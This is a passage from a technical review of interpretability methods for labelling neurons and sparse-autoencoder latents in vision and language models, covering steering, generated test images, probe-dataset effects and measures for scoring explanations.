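| Hybrid, inactive patches hidden | 0.788 | 0.810 | 0.823 |
| Hybrid with heatmaps | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.833 |

Steering alone did worst in every column, and the hybrid beat top images whenever both used the same presentation. Steering is still a useful check on the labels from top images, which tended to score higher when the steering label was similar.

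Steering looked more competitive when Ferrando and colleagues compared the labels by IoU. In the middle layer of Gemma 3, steering's average IoU was 0.211, the same as for top images with the inactive patches hidden. But IoU barely separates good labels from bad ones. In a control with 1,000 latents, replacing the real steering direction with a random one lowered the IoU only from 0.204 to 0.149, while the AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.439.

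The control also shows that the labels depend on the latent and not just on the prompt. The prompt is still of some concern, because the largest version of Gemma 3 described the blank image as a bird in flight even without steering. Two smaller versions correctly described it as blank. The largest version still produced the best steering labels overall, so its labels are worth using, but any label that mentions a bird needs checking.

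Ferrando and colleagues also varied the number of photographs from which they took the top five. Larger datasets gave better labels, but the gains flattened beyond about 15,000 images. Adding steering improved the labels beyond what more photographs achieved. The photographs came from ImageNet, as did the SAE's training data, so the flattening shows only that more images of the same kind stop helping, and a different kind of image might still reveal something new.

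### Labels that describe the context

Ferrando and colleagues call it contextual bias when a label names an animal but the latent responds to the background. In one example, the label from top images was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the label from steering described intertwined branches with small berries. They took the steering label as correct and counted such cases among the 300 latents per encoder on which the two methods disagreed most. The table gives the full counts.

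| Encoder and presentation | Top images | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, inactive patches hidden | 23 | 12 |
| Gemma 3, heatmaps | 125 | 116 |
| InternVL3, inactive patches hidden | 19 | 13 |
| InternVL3, heatmaps | 125 | 117 |

The paper reports the 125 cases for Gemma 3 as 47.7 per cent, but 125 out of 300 is 41.7 per cent, the figure it gives for the same count in InternVL3. It also reports that the hybrid reduces the bias to 38.6 per cent, which is about 3 percentage points below the correct figure, not 9. Hiding the inactive patches has a much larger effect than adding steering.

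The table counts errors in one direction only. Steering scores zero by definition, and any background it described wrongly would count against the other methods.

### Neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys

Generated images can also test descriptions of biological neurons. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied 438 neurons from V1, the first visual area of the macaque cortex, and 205 from V4, an intermediate area. They used "digital twins", neural networks trained to predict each neuron's response to an image.

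For each neuron, they ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through its digital twin and took the 15 with the highest predicted responses. A language model captioned these in detail and summarised what they had in common. For neurons with enough baseline activity to suppress, it did the same for the 15 photographs with the lowest responses. An image generator then made new pictures from the summaries, and the digital twin predicted the neuron's response to them. Each summary was a single guess, and they did not revise it after the test.

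The table shows how often the best generated picture reached the top or bottom 5 per cent of responses to photographs. For comparison, the last column gives the result for random images.

| Area and aim | From descriptions | Random images |
|---|---|---|
| V4, high response | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, low response | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, high response | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, low response | 56.6% | 23.5% |

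The descriptions of V1 neurons included edges, orientation and fine or coarse detail, which neuroscientists already knew to matter in V1. This agreement is reassuring because the procedure did not depend on that knowledge. The descriptions of V4 neurons combined shape, colour and texture.

The criterion for success is more lenient than it looks. Only the best picture for each neuron had to pass, and Lad and colleagues first searched for the rotation, size and position that gave the strongest effect. If one picture in ten passed, the neuron would count as a success, but its activation rate would be only 0.1. Random images went through the same search, so the search alone can't explain the gap between the columns.

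A more serious limitation is that no monkey saw the generated pictures. The study included only neurons whose responses the digital twins predicted well, about half of those recorded in V4, but a twin can still be wrong about unusual images. The training data for the captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twin also overlapped with ImageNet. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting shared biases could inflate the results, and that the descriptions might not hold for other kinds of images.

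### When the generator is at fault

A test with generated images is informative only if the images show what the label describes and little else that could activate the feature. This seems a reasonable assumption for common objects. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) checked it in *CoSy* on the output neurons of image classifiers, for which the class name is the correct label. With ResNet-18, images generated from the correct name had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.47 for images generated from random class names. Generated images also activated the neurons about as strongly as photographs of the same class did.

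But ImageNet classes are an easy case, because generators were trained on many pictures of them. Ji and colleagues also tested their method on a network trained on satellite images. The generated pictures differed visibly from real ones in perspective and texture, and the mean activation rate was 75.5 per cent, compared with 84.4 per cent for a network trained on ordinary scenes.

Generators also often fail when a prompt conflicts with what usually occurs together in their training data, as *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) shows. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the same problem with objects that have unusual attributes. This makes hypotheses harder to test, because the best way to separate two explanations is often to show one thing without another that usually accompanies it.

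If the image generator often fails to draw the concept, a correct label can look wrong. Suppose a label is correct and the neuron responds strongly to 95 per cent of images that show the concept, but only 60 per cent of the generated images show it. If the other images almost never activate the neuron, the activation rate will be about $0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.57$. A mediocre label could get the same score with a generator that always draws the concept.

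The opposite error occurs when the generator adds objects that the prompt doesn't mention. According to *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025), text-to-image models frequently do this. If a prompt for a licence plate produces a whole car, a feature that responds to cars will activate, and the label "licence plate" will appear to be correct.

This could also hide contextual bias. If a latent responds to branches but has the label "bird", a generator that usually puts birds on branches will produce images that activate it. The wrong label would then get a good AUROC. This may partly explain why labels from heatmaps had a higher AUROC than labels from images with the inactive patches hidden, even though the heatmap labels named animals more often in the 300 selected cases. But those cases are too unusual to show whether it does.

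It therefore helps to have a person or a separate vision-language model check the generated images before measuring any activations. Removing images that lack the concept fixes the first error. Fixing the second requires the checker to list what else the images show, so that the next round can test those things separately. Rewording an instruction can also help. The image editor sometimes ignored MAIA's instructions, so Rott Shaham and colleagues had MAIA write "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt" instead of "remove the bowtie", which prevented some failures. If the generator still can't produce the image, a real photograph may be the only way to test the guess.

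## How the choice of probe dataset changes the answer

Real photographs avoid the faults of an image generator, but ranking them shows only which images in the chosen collection activate a feature most. The top images in a different collection may have something else in common and suggest a different label that looks just as convincing.

### One neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia (QNLI), 203,736 from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 from online novels. BERT puts an extra token in front of each sentence, much like the class token of a vision transformer, and they used this token's final vector to represent the sentence. They called each of the vector's 768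 coordinates a neuron and read the ten sentences in each corpus with the highest values for a given neuron.

On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to be about song titles, and its top sentences included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. On QNLI, its top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a bomber in the Battle of Britain. In the novels, its top sentences described a character taking something out, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Someone with only one of these corpora would have had a clear label and no sign that it didn't fit the other two.

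To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, and others the top sentences for a random direction, which is an arbitrary weighted sum of all 768 coordinates. The rest contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were random.

| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | Only one did |
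|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns in neurons' top sentences were also stronger, fitting about 6.8 of the ten sentences on average, compared with 5.1 for random sentences. But the patterns changed with the corpus. After merging patterns that meant the same thing, Bolukbasi and colleagues still counted an average of 2.5 per neuron across the four corpora. It isn't clear how many neurons this average covers, because their table divides the 25 neurons among the corpora, with five to eight in each, rather than listing every neuron under all four.

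### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, and a linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy. Second, sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction often lie close together and share a theme. Third, people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 1.6 patterns per direction, while another found 0.56.

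To see how the first two causes work together, suppose vectors have only two coordinates and each of two corpora covers three topics.

| Corpus and topic | Vector | Neuron (first coordinate) | Direction (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum: songs | (2, 3) | 2 | 3.6 |
| Forum: mathematics | (1, 4) | 1 | 3.8 |
| Forum: jobs | (0, 3) | 0 | 2.4 |
| Novels: taking something out | (2, −3) | 2 | −1.2 |
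| Novels: greetings | (1, −2) | 1 | −1.0 |
| Novels: weather | (0, −3) | 0 | −2.4 |

The neuron's top sentences are about songs when drawn from the forum and about taking something out when drawn from the novels, although these topics are far apart in the space. The arbitrary direction (0.6, 0.8) picks out mathematics in the forum and greetings in the novels. Each of the four lists has a clear theme, but it only reflects which topic happens to lie at the edge of that corpus.

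Combining the corpora into one ranking may hide the disagreement. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), every forum topic scores higher than every topic from the novels, so the top of a combined list would contain only forum questions. Similar separation is common in BERT. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared corpora in pairs, the ranges of their top ten activations overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the others, all ten sentences from one corpus had higher activations than any sentence in the other.

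Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested whether the patterns come from local neighbourhoods. For each direction, they measured how similar its top sentences were to one another and how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the full space, then calculated the overlap between the two distributions. The overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without one. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.0004$), but both values are tiny on a scale that goes up to 1. The result is better evidence that neighbourhoods contribute to the patterns than it is for the paper's conclusion that they are the main source.

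A few odd sentences don't explain the illusion either. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most unusual 1 per cent of the Quora questions, which had filled 48 per cent of all places in the top tens, and the illusion remained.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. For 915 tokens that occur in all four corpora, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether the token became steadily more or less common from band to band. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent showed one in all four corpora. The tokens with the most consistent trends included the quotation mark, "can", "is" and "was", which have more to do with grammar and style than with topics like songs.

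In BERT, random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear theme among a direction's top inputs isn't evidence that the network uses that direction. However, the BERT neurons were coordinates of the residual stream, so there was little reason to expect them to do better than random directions. MLP neurons or SAE latents might do better, but anyone who claims this should include random directions as a control, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem with automatic scoring.

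### The same neurons labelled with two image datasets

For image models, the standard way of labelling neurons used to be Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017. It needs a dataset in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. For neuron $k$, the method sets a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the dataset. Let $M_k(x)$ be the part of image $x$ where the neuron is above this threshold and $L_c(x)$ the part that people labelled as concept $c$. The score is their IoU, with both areas added up over all images:

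$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The neuron gets the label of the concept with the highest score, as long as that score is above 0.04. This cutoff is low partly because $M_k$ is so small. If a concept covers 10 per cent of all pixels, even a neuron that is above its threshold only on that concept can't score more than $0.5/10 = 0.05$. The highest score a concept can get therefore depends on how common it is in the dataset.

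The usual probe dataset is Broden, which combines four image collections (ADE20k, Pascal, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset) and has labels for more than 1,190 objects, parts, scenes, colours and textures. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested whether two of these collections give neurons the same labels. The study used 19,733 images from ADE20k and 10,103 from Pascal to label neurons in a ResNet-18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene. Of these neurons, 123 scored above the 0.04 threshold on both datasets.

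| Neuron | Label from Pascal (IoU) | Label from ADE20k (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | potted plant (0.194) | plant (0.082) |
| 446 | television (0.086) | pool table (0.193) |
| 239 | horse (0.171) | pool table (0.069) |
| 384 | bicycle (0.201) | washing machine (0.043) |
| 257 | bus (0.279) | tent (0.042) |

About half of the neurons got very different labels. The count is 60 in the main text and 69 in the appendix. It depends on what one considers very different, since the appendix includes related pairs such as "car" and "bus" or "sea" and "boat". Other pairs, such as "pool table" and "horse", are clearly unrelated.

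Ramaswamy and colleagues scored both labels on the same dataset to test whether these neurons are polysemantic, with each dataset showing a different meaning. Both labels scored above 0.04 for only seven of the 69 neurons. Several of those seven pairs are things that often occur together, such as "table" and "wineglass", so even these neurons may not have two unrelated meanings.

But the test can miss polysemantic neurons when one of the concepts is rare in the dataset. Suppose a neuron is active on half of all horse pixels and half of all pool-table pixels, and nowhere else. If a dataset has 1,000 pool-table pixels and 40 horse pixels, the neuron is active on 520 pixels. The IoU is $500/1{,}020 = 0.49$ for pool tables and $20/540 = 0.037$ for horses, which is just below the threshold. The test would therefore count it as a pool-table neuron, even though it responds equally to both concepts.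 Such imbalances are realistic, since dogs have a base rate of 12 per cent in Pascal and 0.5 per cent in ADE20k. Polysemanticity may therefore explain more than seven of the cases.

Probe datasets can also differ in how they show the same concept. Images labelled "bedroom" usually show the whole room in ADE20k, but in Pascal they tend to show a person or an animal on a bed. Ramaswamy and colleagues also used each dataset to find directions in the network for 32 concepts, such as "chair" and "water". The directions predicted the concepts well on the dataset used to find them, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, meaning they were almost at right angles.

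### The chance that a dataset contains the trigger

A feature can also get the wrong label because the dataset contains nothing that strongly activates it. If a trigger occurs in a fraction $p$ of images, the chance that at least one of $N$ randomly chosen images contains it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

If a trigger appears in 1 of every 100,000 images, the probability that a random sample of 50,000 images contains it at least once is $1 - 0.99999^{50{,}000} \approx 0.39$. In the other 61 per cent of cases, the top-ranked images all activate the feature for some weaker reason.

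However, one image is rarely enough to suggest a label. If the person or model writing the label sees the top five images and only one contains the trigger, that image may look like an outlier. A probe dataset is much less likely to contain at least five images with the trigger than at least one.

| Images in the dataset | At least one has the trigger | At least five have it |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 39% | 0.02% |
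| 100,000 | 63% | 0.4% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 97% |

The formula assumes that the images are independent, so a dataset with near-duplicates is less useful than one of the same size without them. The value of $p$ also depends on where the images come from. A trigger that appears in 1 of 100,000 web images might never appear in a source that contains only street scenes, and then no value of $N$ is large enough. This is one reason adding more ImageNet photographs can help less and less while a feature's real trigger is still missing.

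If a feature is inactive on all $N$ images, $p$ could still plausibly be as high as about $3/N$, because the chance of missing a trigger that common is $(1 - 3/N)^N \approx 0.05$. A latent that is inactive on 50,000 images could therefore still be active on 1 image in about 17,000, or about 24,000 in a set of 400 million similar images, the size of CLIP's training set.

The evidence doesn't show that such a latent is dead. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of ten million tokens, so a latent they counted as dead might still activate once in every 3.3 million tokens, or 300,000 times in a trillion. Some latents really are dead, because training has left them with weights and a threshold that prevent any natural input from activating them. A ranking can't distinguish these from latents that had no suitable input in the dataset. Running a latent on a different kind of data, or optimising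 an input to activate it, gives some evidence of which kind it is.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, show how much the choice of data matters here. They ran SAE latents from the language model Pythia-160M on samples of 10,000 short passages from different corpora. In the sample from the Pile, 258 latents had at least one activating passage, compared with 215 in the sample from Wikipedia. At least 43 latents were therefore active on the Pile sample but would have looked dead on Wikipedia. The SAE had trained on the Pile, which probably explains part of the difference.

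### The data that trained the autoencoder

The probe dataset determines which inputs people see for an SAE latent, but the SAE's training data determines which latents exist. To study the effect of training data, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. One used the Pile, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots.

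Kissane and colleagues compared how well the chat and Pile SAEs captured the "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's vectors for harmful and harmless instructions. They calculated it from 64 pairs of instructions. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate this direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

They then looked at the top examples for the three latents from each SAE that contributed most to the difference. They used the same four million tokens of chat data for both SAEs, so the probe dataset can't explain the contrast.

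| Rank | SAE trained on chats | SAE trained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | End of a harmful request | Formatting tokens, often after the assistant's answer |
| 2 | End of a harmful request, often sexual | Line breaks, often in text about chemistry |
| 3 | End of a harmless instruction | End of a harmless instruction |

Their explanation is that an SAE has a limited number of latents, so it learns them for what is common in its training data. The Pile contains a lot of text about harmful things but few harmful instructions. The SAE trained on the Pile did have a latent that activated on words such as "bomb", which they interpret as a broader feature for references to harm.

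The usual measures of quality barely reflect this difference. On chat data, the chat SAE explained 81 per cent of the variance in the model's vectors and the Pile SAE explained 75 per cent. On the Pile, the chat SAE explained 74 per cent and the Pile SAE 81 per cent. These gaps of six or seven points are too small to suggest that only one of the SAEs has a clear latent for the end of a harmful request.

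Kissane and colleagues point out that they used one small model, one type of SAE and one training run per dataset. Two SAEs can differ greatly just because of their random starting points, so some of the contrast may be chance. But they got a similar result when they trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen, which has not been trained to chat. An SAE trained on the base version with chat data captured the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat version with the Pile.

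For this reason, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, trained SAEs for the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT on 1.2 million images with captions, not on text alone. To test the SAEs, they replaced the model's internal vectors with the SAEs' reconstructions while the model answered multiple-choice questions about images. Accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced the vectors for the image tokens, but it fell almost to chance when they replaced those for the text as well. They attribute this drop to the difference between the training captions and multiple-choice questions. Replacing more vectors also introduces more error, which could explain part of the drop, but the same replacement worked fairly well on captions the SAEs had not seen, which supports their interpretation.

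If the probe dataset and the SAE's training data come from the same source, they have the same gaps. ImageNet photographs can't reveal that an SAE trained on ImageNet lacks a latent for X-rays.

### Whether SAE latents suffer less than neurons

SAE latents may be less prone to the illusion. Each of BERT's 768 coordinates has a value on every sentence, so sorting sentences by that value always gives a top ten, with no clear cutoff. An SAE latent, by contrast, is zero on most inputs. If a corpus lacks whatever the latent responds to, its activations there should be zero or low, and a researcher who compares them with activations on other corpora will notice the difference. Some latents also work far outside their training data. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent was learned from text but is active on photographs.

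No published experiment seems to have labelled both neurons and SAE latents with several probe datasets to compare them. The closest is a study by van der Ben and colleagues, who had a language model label SAE latents using passages from the Pile, general web text, Wikipedia and computer code. They then converted the labels to vectors and compared them by cosine similarity. The table shows the average similarities for the two language models they studied.

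| What changed between labels | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| The passages, from the same corpus | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| The corpus | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Changing the corpus altered the labels only slightly more than choosing new passages from the same corpus did. This suggests a milder effect than in BERT, where a neuron could appear to respond to song titles on one dataset and dates on another, although this experiment included no neurons. The similarity score of 0.84 is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar the labels of different latents are, because such scores are often high even for unrelated sentences.

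The labels' scores were much less stable than the labels themselves. One test scored each label by how well a language model could use it to pick out the passages that activate the latent. For Pythia, only about 15 per cent of the variation in these scores across corpora came from consistent differences between latents. But the figure was only 18 per cent when van der Ben and colleagues kept the same corpus but drew new passages, so most of the instability can't be due to the corpus.

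The apparent meaning of an individual latent can change in much the same way as that of neuron 221. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes a latent that received specific labels, such as references to violence and death, when its example texts came from a single context, but only vague labels, such as the discussion of a specific, named concept, when they came from different contexts. The paper suggests that the latent may track whatever the current passage is about. If so, each specific label would be right for its own context but wrong as a general description.

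A latent with a good label may also stop working on new data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trained simple classifiers on SAE latents and found that their accuracy fell sharply when the data changed. Removing latents that only happened to correlate with the answer helped only a little, so the paper concludes that the remaining latents do not generalise well. SAE latents are therefore unlikely to be immune to changes in the data, but these findings do not show whether they are more robust than neurons.

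### Several datasets or a better match

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on more than one dataset. This works best if the researcher lists the top inputs for each dataset separately and compares their activations as well as their themes. For neuron 257, "tent" barely passed the threshold on ADE20k, while "bus" scored 0.279 on Pascal, so "bus" is the better guess. For neuron 239, both labels have reasonable scores, so the researcher needs new images that separate the two.

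Several lists can also suggest a broader label. All nine sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues quote for neuron 221 contain a proper name, whether of a singer, a football club or a character in a novel, so "sentences with names" might cover all three meanings. But names are common in all these corpora, and nine sentences chosen from hundreds of thousands will nearly always have something in common. Testing the label would require sentences that contain names but are otherwise unlike the nine.

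Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. To measure the resemblance for a scene classifier, they replaced its last layer with a new one, trained on the probe images to reproduce the original predictions. The new layer matched 75.7 per cent of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7 per cent on Pascal. When they repeated the test on a different network, using images from the bird dataset it had been trained on, the new layer matched 89.3 per cent. By this measure, ADE20k was the better choice for labelling the scene classifier, but still not a close match to its training data.

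Matching the training data doesn't solve the whole problem. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and novels, and all the corpora except the Quora questions came from those same sources. Their top sentences still showed different patterns. The probe dataset would have to include every part of the training data, and even then, the top sentences could all come from one part.

Many companies also keep their training data secret. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this by having each language model generate text from an empty prompt and training SAEs on that text. For Pythia 2.8B, 29 per cent of latents matched between two SAEs that were trained on generated text and differed only in their random starting points. The figure was 13 to 22 per cent for SAEs trained on three instruction datasets, which Pythia had not been trained on. But in the five other models they tested,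 ordinary web text did about as well as generated text or slightly better. This gives little reason to prefer generated text to a broad sample of the web for labelling an SAE's latents.

The probe dataset that best matches the training data may also be wrong for the purpose. A hospital that wants to know what a feature responds to in X-rays should use X-rays, even if the model saw few of them in training. A small, focused set can be very informative, as the pictures of sea otters were for Yang and colleagues. The resulting label describes the feature's behaviour on X-rays and would need another test before being used for ordinary photographs.

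Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to text in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used an SAE trained on chatbot conversations to analyse other collections. When they compared the answers of different chatbots, they relabelled the 200 most relevant latents. With the original labels, the results varied. When they searched the Pile for texts with a given property, the SAE did about as well on average as a standard search method, but for questions about programming its average precision was only 0.20, compared with 0.76 for the standard method. The best-matching label described a user asking for mathematical or programming explanations, which fits chatbot conversations better than the Pile, where programming questions often come from web forums.

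## Choosing inputs to score an explanation

Testing a label also requires a choice of inputs. The usual choice is to show people the top-activating examples again and ask whether they fit the label. This can give a perfect score to a label that misses most of what the feature responds to.

Suppose a probe dataset has 10,000 images and a feature is active on 500 of them. Red sports cars appear in 50 images. All 50 activate the feature, and they fill the top 20 places. The label "red sports car" fits every one of the top 20 images but only a tenth of the 500 that activate the feature. To score it on the whole dataset, give each image a 1 or 0 for whether the feature is active and another for whether the label fits. The correlation between the two is

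$$\rho = \frac{0.005 - 0.05 \times 0.005}{\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}\,\sqrt{0.005 \times 0.995}} \approx 0.31,$$

where 0.05 is the share of images that activate the feature and 0.005 is both the share that show a red sports car and the share that do both.

Now suppose the 500 images are exactly those that show a car of any kind, and 2,000 images show a vehicle.

| Label | Images that fit | Fit among the top 20 | Share of active images that fit | Share of fitting images that are active | Correlation |
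|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red sports car | 50 | 20 | 10% | 100% | 0.31 |
| Car | 500 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Vehicle | 2,000 | 20 | 100% | 25% | 0.46 |

The top 20 images can't distinguish the three labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a label's recall as the share of active images that fit the label, and its precision as the share of fitting images that are active. Rating the top images measures only recall, and only for the strongest activations. Ji and colleagues' activation rate, which uses images generated from the label, measures precision and would give "red sports car" a perfect score.

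### Testing the measures themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng ran two tests on 18 measures, using neurons from vision and language models. The first test removes a neuron's correct label from a random half of the images that have it, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The second adds the label to random images until twice as many have it, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows how often the score fell noticeably.

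| Measure | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUROC, as used with generated images | 52.8% | over 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half top and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation was also best at ranking correct labels above wrong ones for neurons whose function is already known, such as the output neurons of a classifier.

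The paper acknowledges that passing the tests is a minimum requirement. Recall passes the first test because random deletion also removes the label from half of the top images. But a real label that is too narrow may fit all of the top images, as "red sports car" does, and then recall on those images doesn't fall.

Many automatic scores use the kind of sample in the last row of the table. In the example, this sample is the top 20 images plus 20 random ones. On average, the random images include one that activates the feature, four vehicles and almost no red sports cars. The correlation is then about 0.96 for "red sports car" and 0.86 for "vehicle", compared with 0.31 and 0.46 on the full dataset. The correlations are higher on the sample because all the labels are right for the top 20 images, and the random 20 include too few active images to show that "red sports car" is too narrow.

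### Deciding which images to show people

Computing the correlation over all inputs requires knowing whether the label fits each image. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that having three people check a single label against every image in ImageNet's validation set would cost about $600. Checking a small random sample is cheap but often useless for rare concepts. In the example, a random sample of 90 images would contain no red sports car 64 per cent of the time.

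Their solution is importance sampling. Let $a_i$ be the activation on image $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the label fits and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the mean from each and dividing by the standard deviation gives $\bar a_i$ and $\bar c_i$. The correlation over a dataset $D$ is the average of their products:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \bar a_i\,\bar c_i.$$

A few images contribute most of this sum, so it makes sense to check those more often. The method draws image $i$ with probability $q_i$ and then corrects for having drawn some images more often than others:

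$$q_i \propto \left|\bar a_i\,\bar c_i^{\,\text{guess}} + 0.001\right|, \qquad \rho_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{1/|D|}{q_i}\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i.$$

Here $S$ is the sample, and the guess about whether the label fits comes from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. People then check the images and supply the real $c_i$. Estimating the mean and standard deviation of $c$ from the sample requires the same correction.

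In the example, the product is about 61 for each red sports car, −0.31 for each of the other active images, and 0.016 for each inactive one. If SigLIP's predictions were perfect, 91 per cent of the draws would be red sports cars. Each would come up about 180 times as often as in a uniform sample and count for 1/180 as much. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier, because an image that SigLIP scores far too low comes up rarely but has a very large weight when it does.

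Importance sampling was about as accurate as uniform sampling that used 30 times as many images, both in simulations and with real people. Choosing images by their activations alone worked less well than also using SigLIP, but still much better than uniform sampling.

### Combining unreliable ratings

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated the images and gave the wrong answer about 13 per cent of the time. This error rate is a serious problem for rare concepts. If one worker checked all 10,000 images for red sports cars, they would correctly mark about 44 of the 50 that show one, but would also wrongly mark nearly 1,300 that don't.

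Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine the ratings using Bayes' rule. If $k$ out of $m$ people say that the label fits, and $\pi$ is the probability that it fits before anyone has looked, the updated probability is

$$P(c = 1 \mid k, m) = \frac{\pi\,(0.87)^k (0.13)^{m-k}}{\pi\,(0.87)^k (0.13)^{m-k} + (1-\pi)\,(0.13)^k (0.87)^{m-k}}.$$

If two people both say yes, the updated probability that the label fits is 31 per cent when SigLIP's estimate $\pi$ is 1 per cent, and 98 per cent when $\pi$ is 50 per cent. A majority vote would count the label as fitting in both cases. Starting from SigLIP's estimate gave the same accuracy as the other ways of combining ratings at about a fifth of the cost.

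The formula assumes that people make independent mistakes at the same rate on every image. The 13 per cent figure comes from five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard", so the error rate is probably higher for vague labels.

Each rating cost 0.4 cents. With 90 images and two people rating each image, testing one label cost $0.72, and the full study of 1,000 labels cost $720. Reaching the same accuracy with uniform sampling and ordinary pooling would have cost an estimated $108,000. In the trial with real workers, the budget of $0.72 per label gave an average error of 12 to 16 per cent of the true correlation.

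### Which labelling methods did best

The 1,000 labels came from applying five methods to 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). Two of the methods, CLIP-Dissect and MAIA, were described earlier. INVERT chooses the dataset category that best separates high from low activations, and Describe-and-Dissect uses a language model to describe the images that activate the neuron most. Linear Explanations fits a weighted sum of concepts to predict the activation over its whole range, though this study limited it to one concept. The table shows the average correlation, with the starting probability $\pi$ either fixed at 1 per cent or taken from SigLIP.

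| Method | ResNet-50, fixed | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT, fixed | ViT, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |

Linear Explanations did best in every column, and CLIP-Dissect had the second-highest average. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the methods based on language models did worse because they focus on the top images and so produce labels that are too specific. The researchers also found the quality of those labels less consistent.

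Linear Explanations won, but the result calls for some caution because the method learned its labels from SigLIP, which also supplied the starting probabilities in two of the columns. It still won without them, although its lead over Describe-and-Dissect on ResNet-50 was then only slightly more than one standard error. Oikarinen and Weng also developed both Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect, so a replication by another group would be useful.

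All the correlations are low, and the best average is below the 0.31 for "red sports car". Rater errors lower the scores, and no single concept can describe a polysemantic neuron well. When SigLIP replaced the human raters and Linear Explanations could combine concepts, its score on the ViT rose from 0.297 to 0.349, with an average of 1.8 concepts per neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues expect descriptions from top images to work better for SAE latents, but they didn't test any latents.

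### An automated score for vision

A language model can also test a label by using it to predict activations. Bills and colleagues introduced this method, the automated interpretability score, in 2023 for neurons in language models. One model writes a label from texts that activate the neuron. A second model, the simulator, uses the label to predict the activation at each token of new texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

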